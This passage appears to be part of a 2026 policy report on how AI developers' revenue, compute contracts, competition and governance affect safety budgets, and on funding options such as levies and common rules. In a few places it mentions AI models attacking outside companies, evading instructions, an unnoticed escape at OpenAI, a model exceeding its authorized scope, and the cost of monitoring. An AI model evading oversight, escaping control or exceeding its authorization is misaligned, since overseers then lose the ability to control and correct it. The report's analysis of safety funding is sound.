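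Even a close match between grades and revenue could have several explanations. A company with more revenue can hire more safety researchers, pay for outside testing and publish longer reports, so higher sales could cause better grades. Skilled researchers could improve both a company's models and its safety work. DeepSeek's low prices hold down its revenue whatever customers think of its safety. With nine companies, one unusual case could also change the result.

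Many of the indicators concern things a buyer may never notice, such as whistleblower protection. A better test would compare revenue with grades for harms to customers. Even the "current harms" grade is too broad for that, because it combines user privacy and benchmark results with military use of AI.

Changes over time are slightly more informative. OpenAI's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while its revenue grew quickly. Anthropic kept its C+ as its revenue multiplied. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Such pledges mainly protect people other than the buyer and seller, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers kept buying more. Those customers may have objected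 but found the models too useful to give up, or they may not have known that the pledges had changed.

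## What can cut a safety budget

Customers kept buying after developers weakened their promises to pause, so strong sales don't guarantee a safety budget. Four things could shrink that budget: computing bills that stay fixed when customers leave, revenue that depends on a steady supply of new models, rivals with fewer safeguards, and shareholders who want higher profits. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models for safety reasons, but money was plentiful then. If sales fell, developers would probably first cut the safeguards that customers dislike, because removing them can bring in revenue as well as save money.

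### Fixed computing bills and customers who can leave

Press totals for Anthropic's computing contracts range from $417 billion to $807 billion, partly because the company kept signing new contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* takes the $518 billion from a confidential draft of the prospectus and reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of it in any case. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the $807 billion as fixed debt, because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

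Anthropic's own total in the November amendment is $895.4 billion. It excludes $150 billion to $175 billion more that the company may pay under deals with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

The terms of the contracts matter as much as the total. The table shows five of the largest contracts. The Google figure is a newer one from Rijo, and the other details come from Tom's Hardware's description of the October prospectus.

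| Partner | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
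| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so its revenue must grow a lot just to cover what it has ordered.

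Fixed bills magnify any fall in revenue. In the first half of 2026, computing cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue. If those bills can't change in the short run, then

fall in what is left = fall in revenue ÷ (1 − computing's share of revenue)

A 10% fall in revenue would shrink the money left for everything else by 10% ÷ 0.45, or about 22%. That money pays safety researchers' salaries along with everyone else's. (Resellers' fees would fall along with sales, which softens the blow a little.)

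The computing power that safety researchers use is part of the fixed bill, so taking it away from them saves no money while the contracts run, but it does free up chips. A developer losing customers to a better model will want those chips to train its next one, so a safety team could lose much of its computing power even if its dollar budget isn't cut.

If Anthropic needed cash quickly, its contract with SpaceXAI would be a much better target for cuts than safety research. At full delivery, the contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, roughly 50 times the earlier estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research. Cancelling it would still hurt safety researchers if they had to share fewer chips with everyone else.

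Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers, which reduces the risk of a sudden loss of revenue. In 2025 its two largest customers each brought in 12% of its revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together brought in about 25% over those months and 21% in the third quarter, according to figures from Sacra, an investor research site. Anthropic warns that some customers' shares of revenue may rise again. Losing a customer that brought in just under 10% would have about the effect calculated above.

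Customers who pay by use can cut their spending by sending fewer requests, without ending a contract. Such customers accounted for about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spend on Claude.

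On the other hand, many firms would struggle to leave their main AI supplier. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if that supplier shut down the next day. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone to comply with an order to block foreign nationals. That gave its customers a reason to prepare for a shutdown. A technology executive told ITPro that teams with a backup barely noticed. A firm with a backup can also leave more easily over price or safety friction.

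Falling prices could shrink revenue even if no customers leave. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues there that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. After a cut that deep, use must be ten times as high to bring in the same revenue. Use by Anthropic's customers has grown that fast in the past year, but the company took on its computing bills assuming that use would keep growing for many more years.

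### The cost of waiting for a new model

Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that depends this much on new models has a reason to resist long safety tests, because during the delay its newest product gets older and its customers look at what competitors have released.

The 80% overstates the danger, though. When a developer releases a better model at a similar price, most of its customers move to it, and their payments then count as revenue from the new model. Many would have kept paying for the old one. If 70% would have stayed for another six weeks, the delay puts only 30% of that revenue at risk. Nobody outside the company can know the real percentage, and it probably depends on what rivals release in those weeks.

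A failed training run can also reduce the time left for safety tests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and that a run can take weeks or months. Suppose a developer plans four months of training and six weeks of safety tests before a release it has promised to large customers. If a failure delays training by a month, the developer can either postpone the release or finish the tests in two weeks. The shorter tests wouldn't appear as a cut in the budget, because the safety team would have the same staff and computers as before.

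The faster a company improves its models, the more progress it loses with each week of delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

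The need for safety work may grow just as quickly, so a safety budget can fall short without shrinking. In its November amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which according to Rijo would trigger extra safety rules. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

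### Rivals with fewer safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

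Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone makes the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. In October, according to Yeni Şafak, it also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. A developer that loses customers to a rival's better model has less money for all research, including safety.

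The argument has some force, because a developer that pauses for a year while others continue could lose most of its revenue, and then be unable to pay for safety research or influence anyone else. But a promise that applies only to a developer with a comfortable lead does not apply in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards is strongest. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, so none of them has to stop. The newsletter Transformer covered the change in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

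In his commentary on the October prospectus, thezvi reads Anthropic's position similarly. He concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators but otherwise won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks it downplayed to investors how much it was willing to pay for safety.

Competition sometimes helps safety too. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "become much more interested" in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise these practices to improve their chances of getting the job. Recruitment may protect safety budgets better than sales do, since AI researchers know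 far more about a developer's safety work than most customers do.

### Shareholders and founder control

Shareholders can press a company to cut spending by voting or by selling their shares. At Anthropic, voting will get them almost nowhere. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who has the power instead:

- The seven founders together hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. It gives them no right to any profit.
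- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the majority of the board.
- Ordinary shareholders get one vote per share, which can't outweigh the founders' share even if all of them vote together.

Anthropic's directors can cite its status as a public benefit corporation to defend an expensive safety program even if the program lowers the share price, but they could also defend a small one.

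The founders can therefore protect the safety budget from shareholders, but hardly anyone can stop the founders from cutting it. thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust, which he thinks resembles a good corporate governance body more than an AI safety body. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The founders' special share will eventually expire, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company after that.

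Selling shares gives shareholders more influence because it can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. To raise $20 billion at $106 a share, a company has to sell about 189 million shares. At $80, it has to sell 250 million, about a third more. Employees paid partly in shares also lose money and may leave. Anthropic has enough cash to ignore this for a while, but probably not for as long as its computing contracts last.

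Suppliers and lenders may matter more than shareholders in a crisis. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, rent it computers, resell its models and compete with it. Reuters reports that they can also see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing power. They can affect what Anthropic can afford without using shareholder votes. Lenders expect their interest whatever a company's public purpose is. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the grade that cautious investors require.

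### Delays and staff transfers in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably as intended, and it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

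Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Glass.ai had counted 119 people working on safety at the company. If that count was about right, the new transfers would nearly double it, though Glass.ai's definition may have excluded security engineers. At the earlier assumption of $1 million per person, 100 people cost $100 million a year. Anthropic was already paying their salaries, so the transfers reduce its work on more capable models rather than add to its payroll.

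These decisions contradict the simplest version of the argument about rivals. Anthropic slowed down without an agreement with anyone, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause and about a month after thezvi concluded that it wouldn't do so alone. It also limited what it gave up. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Customers want more computing power than Anthropic has, so it could use some of the chips meant for pretraining to serve them and earn extra revenue.

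OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought. A model that exceeds what customers authorize would also have been hard to sell to businesses. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed revenue for safety than it first appears, but it does show that the company was willing to disappoint customers who had expected the model.

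### One day's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's announcement. Several explanations fit this rise equally well, and investors rewarding caution is one of them.

Amodei also wrote in the announcement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day as this passage attracted attention. Investors who sold those shares because they thought Claude could replace the companies' products had an equally good reason to buy shares in Anthropic.

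Anthropic's shares had also traded on only six earlier days. To separate the effect of an announcement from ordinary movements, economists usually calculate

unusual change = actual change − β × change in the market

where β is how strongly the share normally responds to the market. They estimate β from months of prices, and here there was little more than a week of them. The price of a newly listed company also tends to swing widely while investors work out what it is worth. Anthropic's had jumped by 38% on its first day without any delay to explain it.

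Even if investors did welcome the delay, they were reacting to a six-week delay at a company with rapidly growing sales. They might react very differently to a six-month delay after a bad quarter. A better test would compare many safety delays at several listed developers, including some that came as a surprise and were announced without other news.

### Why spending after incidents may not last

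Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but he announced it after months in which models had attacked outside companies or evaded their instructions. Governments and the public were also paying close attention at the time. Spending that depends on attention tends to fall when the attention fades. For example, a manager who lends her best engineers to a security project for a few months will probably want them back.

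Some of the results remain after the spending ends. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and those fixes stay in place when the engineers return to their old teams. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But it can end staff transfers and training delays at any time.

It is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the new model for research that makes future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work. This rule slows research more as models become more useful to researchers, so the pressure to drop it will grow.

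Some evidence suggests that commitments are already weakening. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to thezvi, by the time of Amodei's November essay the companies were giving evaluators some access, but less than promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and take a lot of effort. Both companies were still urging the industry to be careful during this period.

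### What a developer would cut first

What can cut a safety budget depends on what the developer is short of. A developer short of customers has the strongest reason to weaken the safeguards that customers complain about. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, winning back 1% of revenue would add about $580 million a year in margin before resellers' fees. Ending all computing for safety research would free up perhaps $700–780 million a year, based on the estimate for the first half of 2026. A single unpopular safeguard could therefore affect the company's finances almost as much as all its computing for safety research.

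The retention rule for Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern, since Anthropic offered an exemption within three months. Its revenue was still growing quickly then, so a company with falling sales might make concessions much sooner.

A developer short of computing power may be tempted to cut monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, far more than most research projects use. In the earlier example of a $100 million training run, switching it off would save $12 million. But OpenAI recently had an unnoticed escape, and the consequences included two weeks without training its newest models. A developer with that experience will probably keep its monitoring for now, but after two years of only false alarms, it might decide to save the $12 million.

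A developer that is short of cash can cut long-term research without any customer noticing. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI wasn't running out of money at the time, so a developer can put other priorities ahead of long-term research even in good years.

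Team closures are an imperfect measure of such cuts. OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members to other parts of the company, according to Platformer. The team had mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, so its closure is little evidence of a cut in research spending. A developer can also break up a safety team and have its members continue the same work elsewhere, or take away a team's computers but keep its name, so that outsiders see no change.

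## Fixed shares, levies and common rules

A developer can cut long-term safety research without customers noticing, and customers can often avoid safeguards they dislike. Safety funding would be less vulnerable to both problems if developers reserved a fixed share of their resources for it, governments put a levy on all AI use, or laws required every developer to take the same precautions. Outsiders can't yet check whether a developer is keeping a promise to reserve a fixed share, and a levy would miss people who run models on their own computers. Common rules do the most to stop customers from leaving a provider over its safeguards, but the main laws passed so far require developers to disclose their precautions without requiring them to spend any particular amount on them.

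### Promises of a fixed share

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team was smaller than it sounds. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it ran over four years and didn't apply to computing power OpenAI bought later.

Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of computing power in the first year and that amount doubled each year, for a total of 1,500 units over the four years. The wording of the pledge allows two readings. If it meant 20 units every year, the safety team would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20 units for the whole four years, the team would get just over 1%.

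Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to the pledged 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the four-year pledge. A pledge with a published amount for each year would have exposed the shortfall sooner.

Safety funding set as a share of each year's budget would at least grow with the company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research computing in the one week it measured, so a third would be more than five times as much. At a third, computing for safety research would have cost about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 instead of $390 million,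 based on the earlier estimate. The gap is probably somewhat smaller, because "ethical use" may include work that Anthropic didn't count as safety.

### Customers or capability research

A developer with a limited number of chips can give safety work more computing power only by taking it from something else. In a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from the chips that serve customers with taking it from those used for capability research, which makes models more able. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the results.

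The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can do a programmer's job and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At the start, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the danger that people permanently lose control of AI, but it won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. It also won't let any advance in capability arrive more than 12 months late.

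Danger in any month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model that capable in use for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Safety knowledge accumulates faster when safety research has a larger share s of the computing power:

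speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Half of a developer's learning comes from studying the models it has already released, which needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately but doesn't delay new capabilities. If the chips come from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. Halving capability research's share of chips postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months, partly because the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months.

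Slower capability research exposes people to each dangerous model for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time to prepare for the next one. With Gan's numbers, the extra preparation time reduces danger more than the longer exposure increases it, so moving a chip to safety work from capability research removes about 25% more danger than moving one from customers.

Which source involves the smaller loss depends on whether customers can use the capability researchers' chips once the period ends and the researchers no longer need them. Any delay keeps a large benefit from customers if they can use all those chips, but they lose little by waiting if they can't.

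| Customers' share of computing power after the period | Services lost by taking chips from capability research instead of customers | Danger removed by doing so | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% more | 25% more | Customers |
| 63.5% | 25% more | 25% more | Equal |
| 45% | 6% less | 25% more | Capability research |

The threshold is therefore 63.5%. It rises if the regulator lets customers lose more services, because each further cut hurts them more than the last. Once the limit on lost services passes about 30%, taking resources for further safety work from capability research loses less value than cutting services further, even if customers could use every chip the research frees.

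### The advantage of spending early

If customers give up enough chips to raise safety research's share from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If safety research instead gets more than a third of the chips at first and its share gradually returns to 5% by the midpoint of the capability scale, the probability falls to 51%. Customers lose the same amount of services in both cases.

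Early spending works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also give up less at that stage, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. Letting the regulator also take chips from capability research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

Gan repeats the calculation with a starting probability of 25%, which falls to 14%. Total danger H falls by nearly half in both calculations, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

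These results depend on several assumptions:

- The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They are judgments rather than measurements.
- The same example puts the risk at 40% if developers have to show that their models are safe. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how productive safety research is.
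- Gan chose the initial shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and the square root in the learning formula.
- The danger ends when the period does. In a variant where it continues, the rule with constant shares leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%.
- One developer obeys the regulator, and its customers can't move to another.

The fall from 75% to 51% thus depends heavily on the assumption that a year of safety research would achieve a great deal. The comparison between the two sources is more useful than the probabilities because it doesn't change with the starting risk.

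Even that comparison depends on the developer. With the regulator's limit at 11.5%, capability research should give up the chips whenever it uses more than 64% of them. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that capability research should give up the chips. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%. OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, which suggests that customers should give up the chips instead, if they could use the freed chips.

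The model contains no prices, which is its largest gap for a report on usage revenue. Raising safety's share to 14.8% takes away about 22% of customers' chips. If Anthropic's sales fell by 22% and its computing bills stayed at 55% of its original revenue, the money left for everything else would fall by almost half. The company could recover some of that by charging more for scarce capacity. But losing services is a kind of safety friction, and in reality customers can switch to a rival that hasn't cut back.

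Customers would have less reason to leave if every developer reserved computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project proposes legal minimum shares of computing power for transparent safety research and for customers. Auditors would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because the same work can serve both. Anthropic's 6% figure relies on what Gan calls "best-effort labels" for one week. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for independent auditors but doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research for them to check.

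### A tax on tokens

A government could collect money from all paid AI use instead of relying on developers to set it aside. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for its users. They want it to protect public revenue, because governments depend heavily on taxing wages and could lose that income if AI replaces many workers. The money would pay for safety research only if a legislature reserved it for that purpose.

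The tax would be a percentage of the bill. At a rate of 10%, a provider that charges $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would calculate the amount and report it, because a developer could bill customers for one number of tokens and tell the tax office a lower one. Irwin and colleagues describe three stages of checking:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's token count with its own records, without looking inside the model.
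2. If it can't confirm the count, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model produced its answers.

Researchers don't yet know how to do the first two reliably, according to Irwin and colleagues, so for now a government would need the third. Developers would resist it because it exposes trade secrets. The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest, since Google would be checking its own models, and both Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic.

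Irwin and colleagues would exempt business-to-business use and tax only final consumption, so that the tax doesn't discourage companies from investing in AI. A 1% safety levy on all of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace would raise $678 million a year, but exempting enterprise customers, who bring in about 80% of that revenue, would leave about $136 million. The levy would recover some of the lost money if firms that build Claude into consumer products paid it on their own sales. The exemption is also harder to justify for a safety levy, since criminals can misuse a model through a business account too.

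A percentage levy falls mostly on expensive models. One percent of the price of a million output tokens is 40 cents for Claude Fable 5.2 and less than a cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the levy widens the price gap by 39 cents. A fixed charge of 10 cents per million tokens would leave the gap unchanged, but it would add over 11% to DeepSeek's price and only 0.25% to Fable's. A government would prefer the fixed charge if it wants to avoid pushing customers towards open-weight models, and the percentage if it wants to raise the most money from the biggest spenders.

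### What a token tax would miss

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to report its usage. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how a company uses it. Neither would easily cover a small model running on an ordinary office computer.

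Foreign providers are easier to reach in principle, because the tax depends on where the customer is. A customer in Greece would pay the Greek tax on an American model, and the developer couldn't avoid it by moving its data centers to a low-tax country. But if the provider and its cloud company are both abroad, Greece may have no one it can collect from. Large providers would probably comply to keep access to the market, but small ones might not.

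The provider's home government may also object. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries act together. A shared tax would also come closer to covering every seller, which lets it raise new money rather than just move existing profit.

Governments could instead tax computing by charging for each calculation a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues consider this option and expect it to be easier to check, but they prefer taxing tokens because a more efficient model would owe less computing tax for the same answer. A computing tax could also apply to the training of new models, whereas a token tax on sales leaves capability research untaxed. Irwin and colleagues don't discuss this advantage for safety funding.

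Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should pay for safety research. Companies that run models privately would also pay this tax when they buy chips, but not on chips they already own.

### Tax credits and penalties

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. They also propose tax penalties that rise for companies that don't comply, which would fund public safety research.

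A research tax credit shifts part of the cost from the developer to taxpayers. With a 20% credit, a developer that spends $800 million on safety research pays $160 million less tax. If it would have spent $700 million anyway, the government gives up $160 million to obtain $100 million of extra research. Applying the credit only to spending above an earlier level would cost about $20 million if that level were $700 million. A company without taxable profits would get nothing at first unless the government paid the credit in cash.

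The customer credit addresses avoidance more directly. If a firm would tolerate $17 of safety friction before leaving, a $5 credit for staying with a certified provider raises that limit to $22. But most of the money would go to customers who had no plans to leave, and someone would have to decide which models qualify as safe.

Penalties raise less money as more companies comply, and none when they all do. A public research program that relied on them would lose its funding just as the rules began to work, even though many research problems would remain. Penalties are therefore better suited to changing developers' behavior than to funding a permanent institute.

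### Laws that require disclosure

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) names three state laws that Anthropic had supported: SB 53 in California, SB 315 in Illinois and the RAISE Act in New York, which takes effect in January 2027. It describes them as transparency legislation, which aims to have developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

Disclosure can shame a developer into spending more on safety, but the developer can instead write a reassuring report. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

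The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and that it hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The reason may be uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. A company that reports every incident will look less safe than competitors that read the law narrowly.

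### Common safeguards and the incentive to switch

Requiring providers to apply the same safeguard removes one reason for customers to switch between them. In the earlier example, a firm would tolerate up to $17 of friction before moving from a closed model to an open-weight one. If a second closed provider offers an equally good model at the same price without the safeguard, and moving to it costs $5, the firm will leave the first provider over any friction above $5. If the law requires the safeguard at both, switching between them saves the firm no friction, so it will again tolerate up to $17 before moving to the open-weight model.

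Common rules don't remove that second limit. If the safeguard costs the firm $20, the firm will move to the open-weight model unless that model's host must apply the safeguard too. A rule that covers only developers therefore stops them from competing with one another by dropping safeguards, but customers can still move to unregulated hosts or run models themselves.

The rule would also have to cover exemptions, because providers that could still exempt large customers would compete over exemptions instead. Anthropic's dispute over data retention shows why such a rule is hard to write. A law requiring every provider to keep 30 days of records would have prevented OpenAI from winning customers with zero retention. But if the law had also required the provider to hold the records, Anthropic couldn't have moved them to its customers' own cloud accounts. A better law would require that the records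 be searchable and let providers find the least annoying way to do it.

### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Mathur summarizes what they would require:

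- Developers would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and regulators could block their release or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
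- Developers couldn't train or release models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

None of these principles sets a safety budget, but the power to block a release could have a stronger effect than a fixed percentage. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a developer that couldn't release its next model would soon lose sales. It would have to fund safety work to keep earning usage revenue, even if no customer asked for that work. The amount it spent would depend on how demanding the tests were.

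A common rule puts each developer at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, as the waiting period shows. A developer that waits alone for two months can lose its lead over rivals only a few months behind, but if all the leading American developers wait, their order stays roughly the same. Chinese developers would not have to wait, and Amodei puts their models six to 12 months behind, so repeated delays could reduce the American lead.

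Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one careless company can endanger the public even if the others behave well. He also wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable for harm, even if they comply with the new rules. thezvi agrees on both points but notes that the tests will matter only if failing them has consequences.

Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Federal legislation has largely stalled, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may try to pass a bill despite his opposition (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

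### Whether common rules favor large firms

Many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If tests, reports and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest pace, 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that such rules let established laboratories shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

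Size thresholds address much of the complaint about cost. A framework that Anthropic published in June would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would pay nothing.

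The thresholds also let customers move to companies the rules don't cover. A company that only hosts other developers' open-weight models doesn't train large models itself, so the rules presumably wouldn't apply to it however much it earned. A developer with $490 million in revenue would have a reason to delay its growth, or to sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Phasing the duties in as revenue rises would weaken that reason. Imposing duties on large hosts would leave customers fewer exempt companies to switch to, but it would also make open-weight models more expensive to use.

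Even with thresholds, someone has to decide who should write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader more than its rivals.

The bill Anthropic drafted for Congress gives some support to this suspicion. Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge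 in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Later that month, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

But the bill would also impose duties on Anthropic. The company would have to publish its safety plans and protect whistleblowers, and outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. A rule that benefits a leading company can still be a good rule, but the benefit is a reason for Congress to take evidence from smaller developers, customers and people who never use AI before it copies the company's draft.

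### Foundations, donations and public institutes

Foundations, private donors and governments can pay for safety research regardless of how much safety friction customers will accept. They can also fund work that a developer might avoid, such as a study of whether its safeguards fail. The main difficulty is scale. A foundation that spends 5% of its endowment each year would need an endowment of about $13.6 billion to match 1% of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue.

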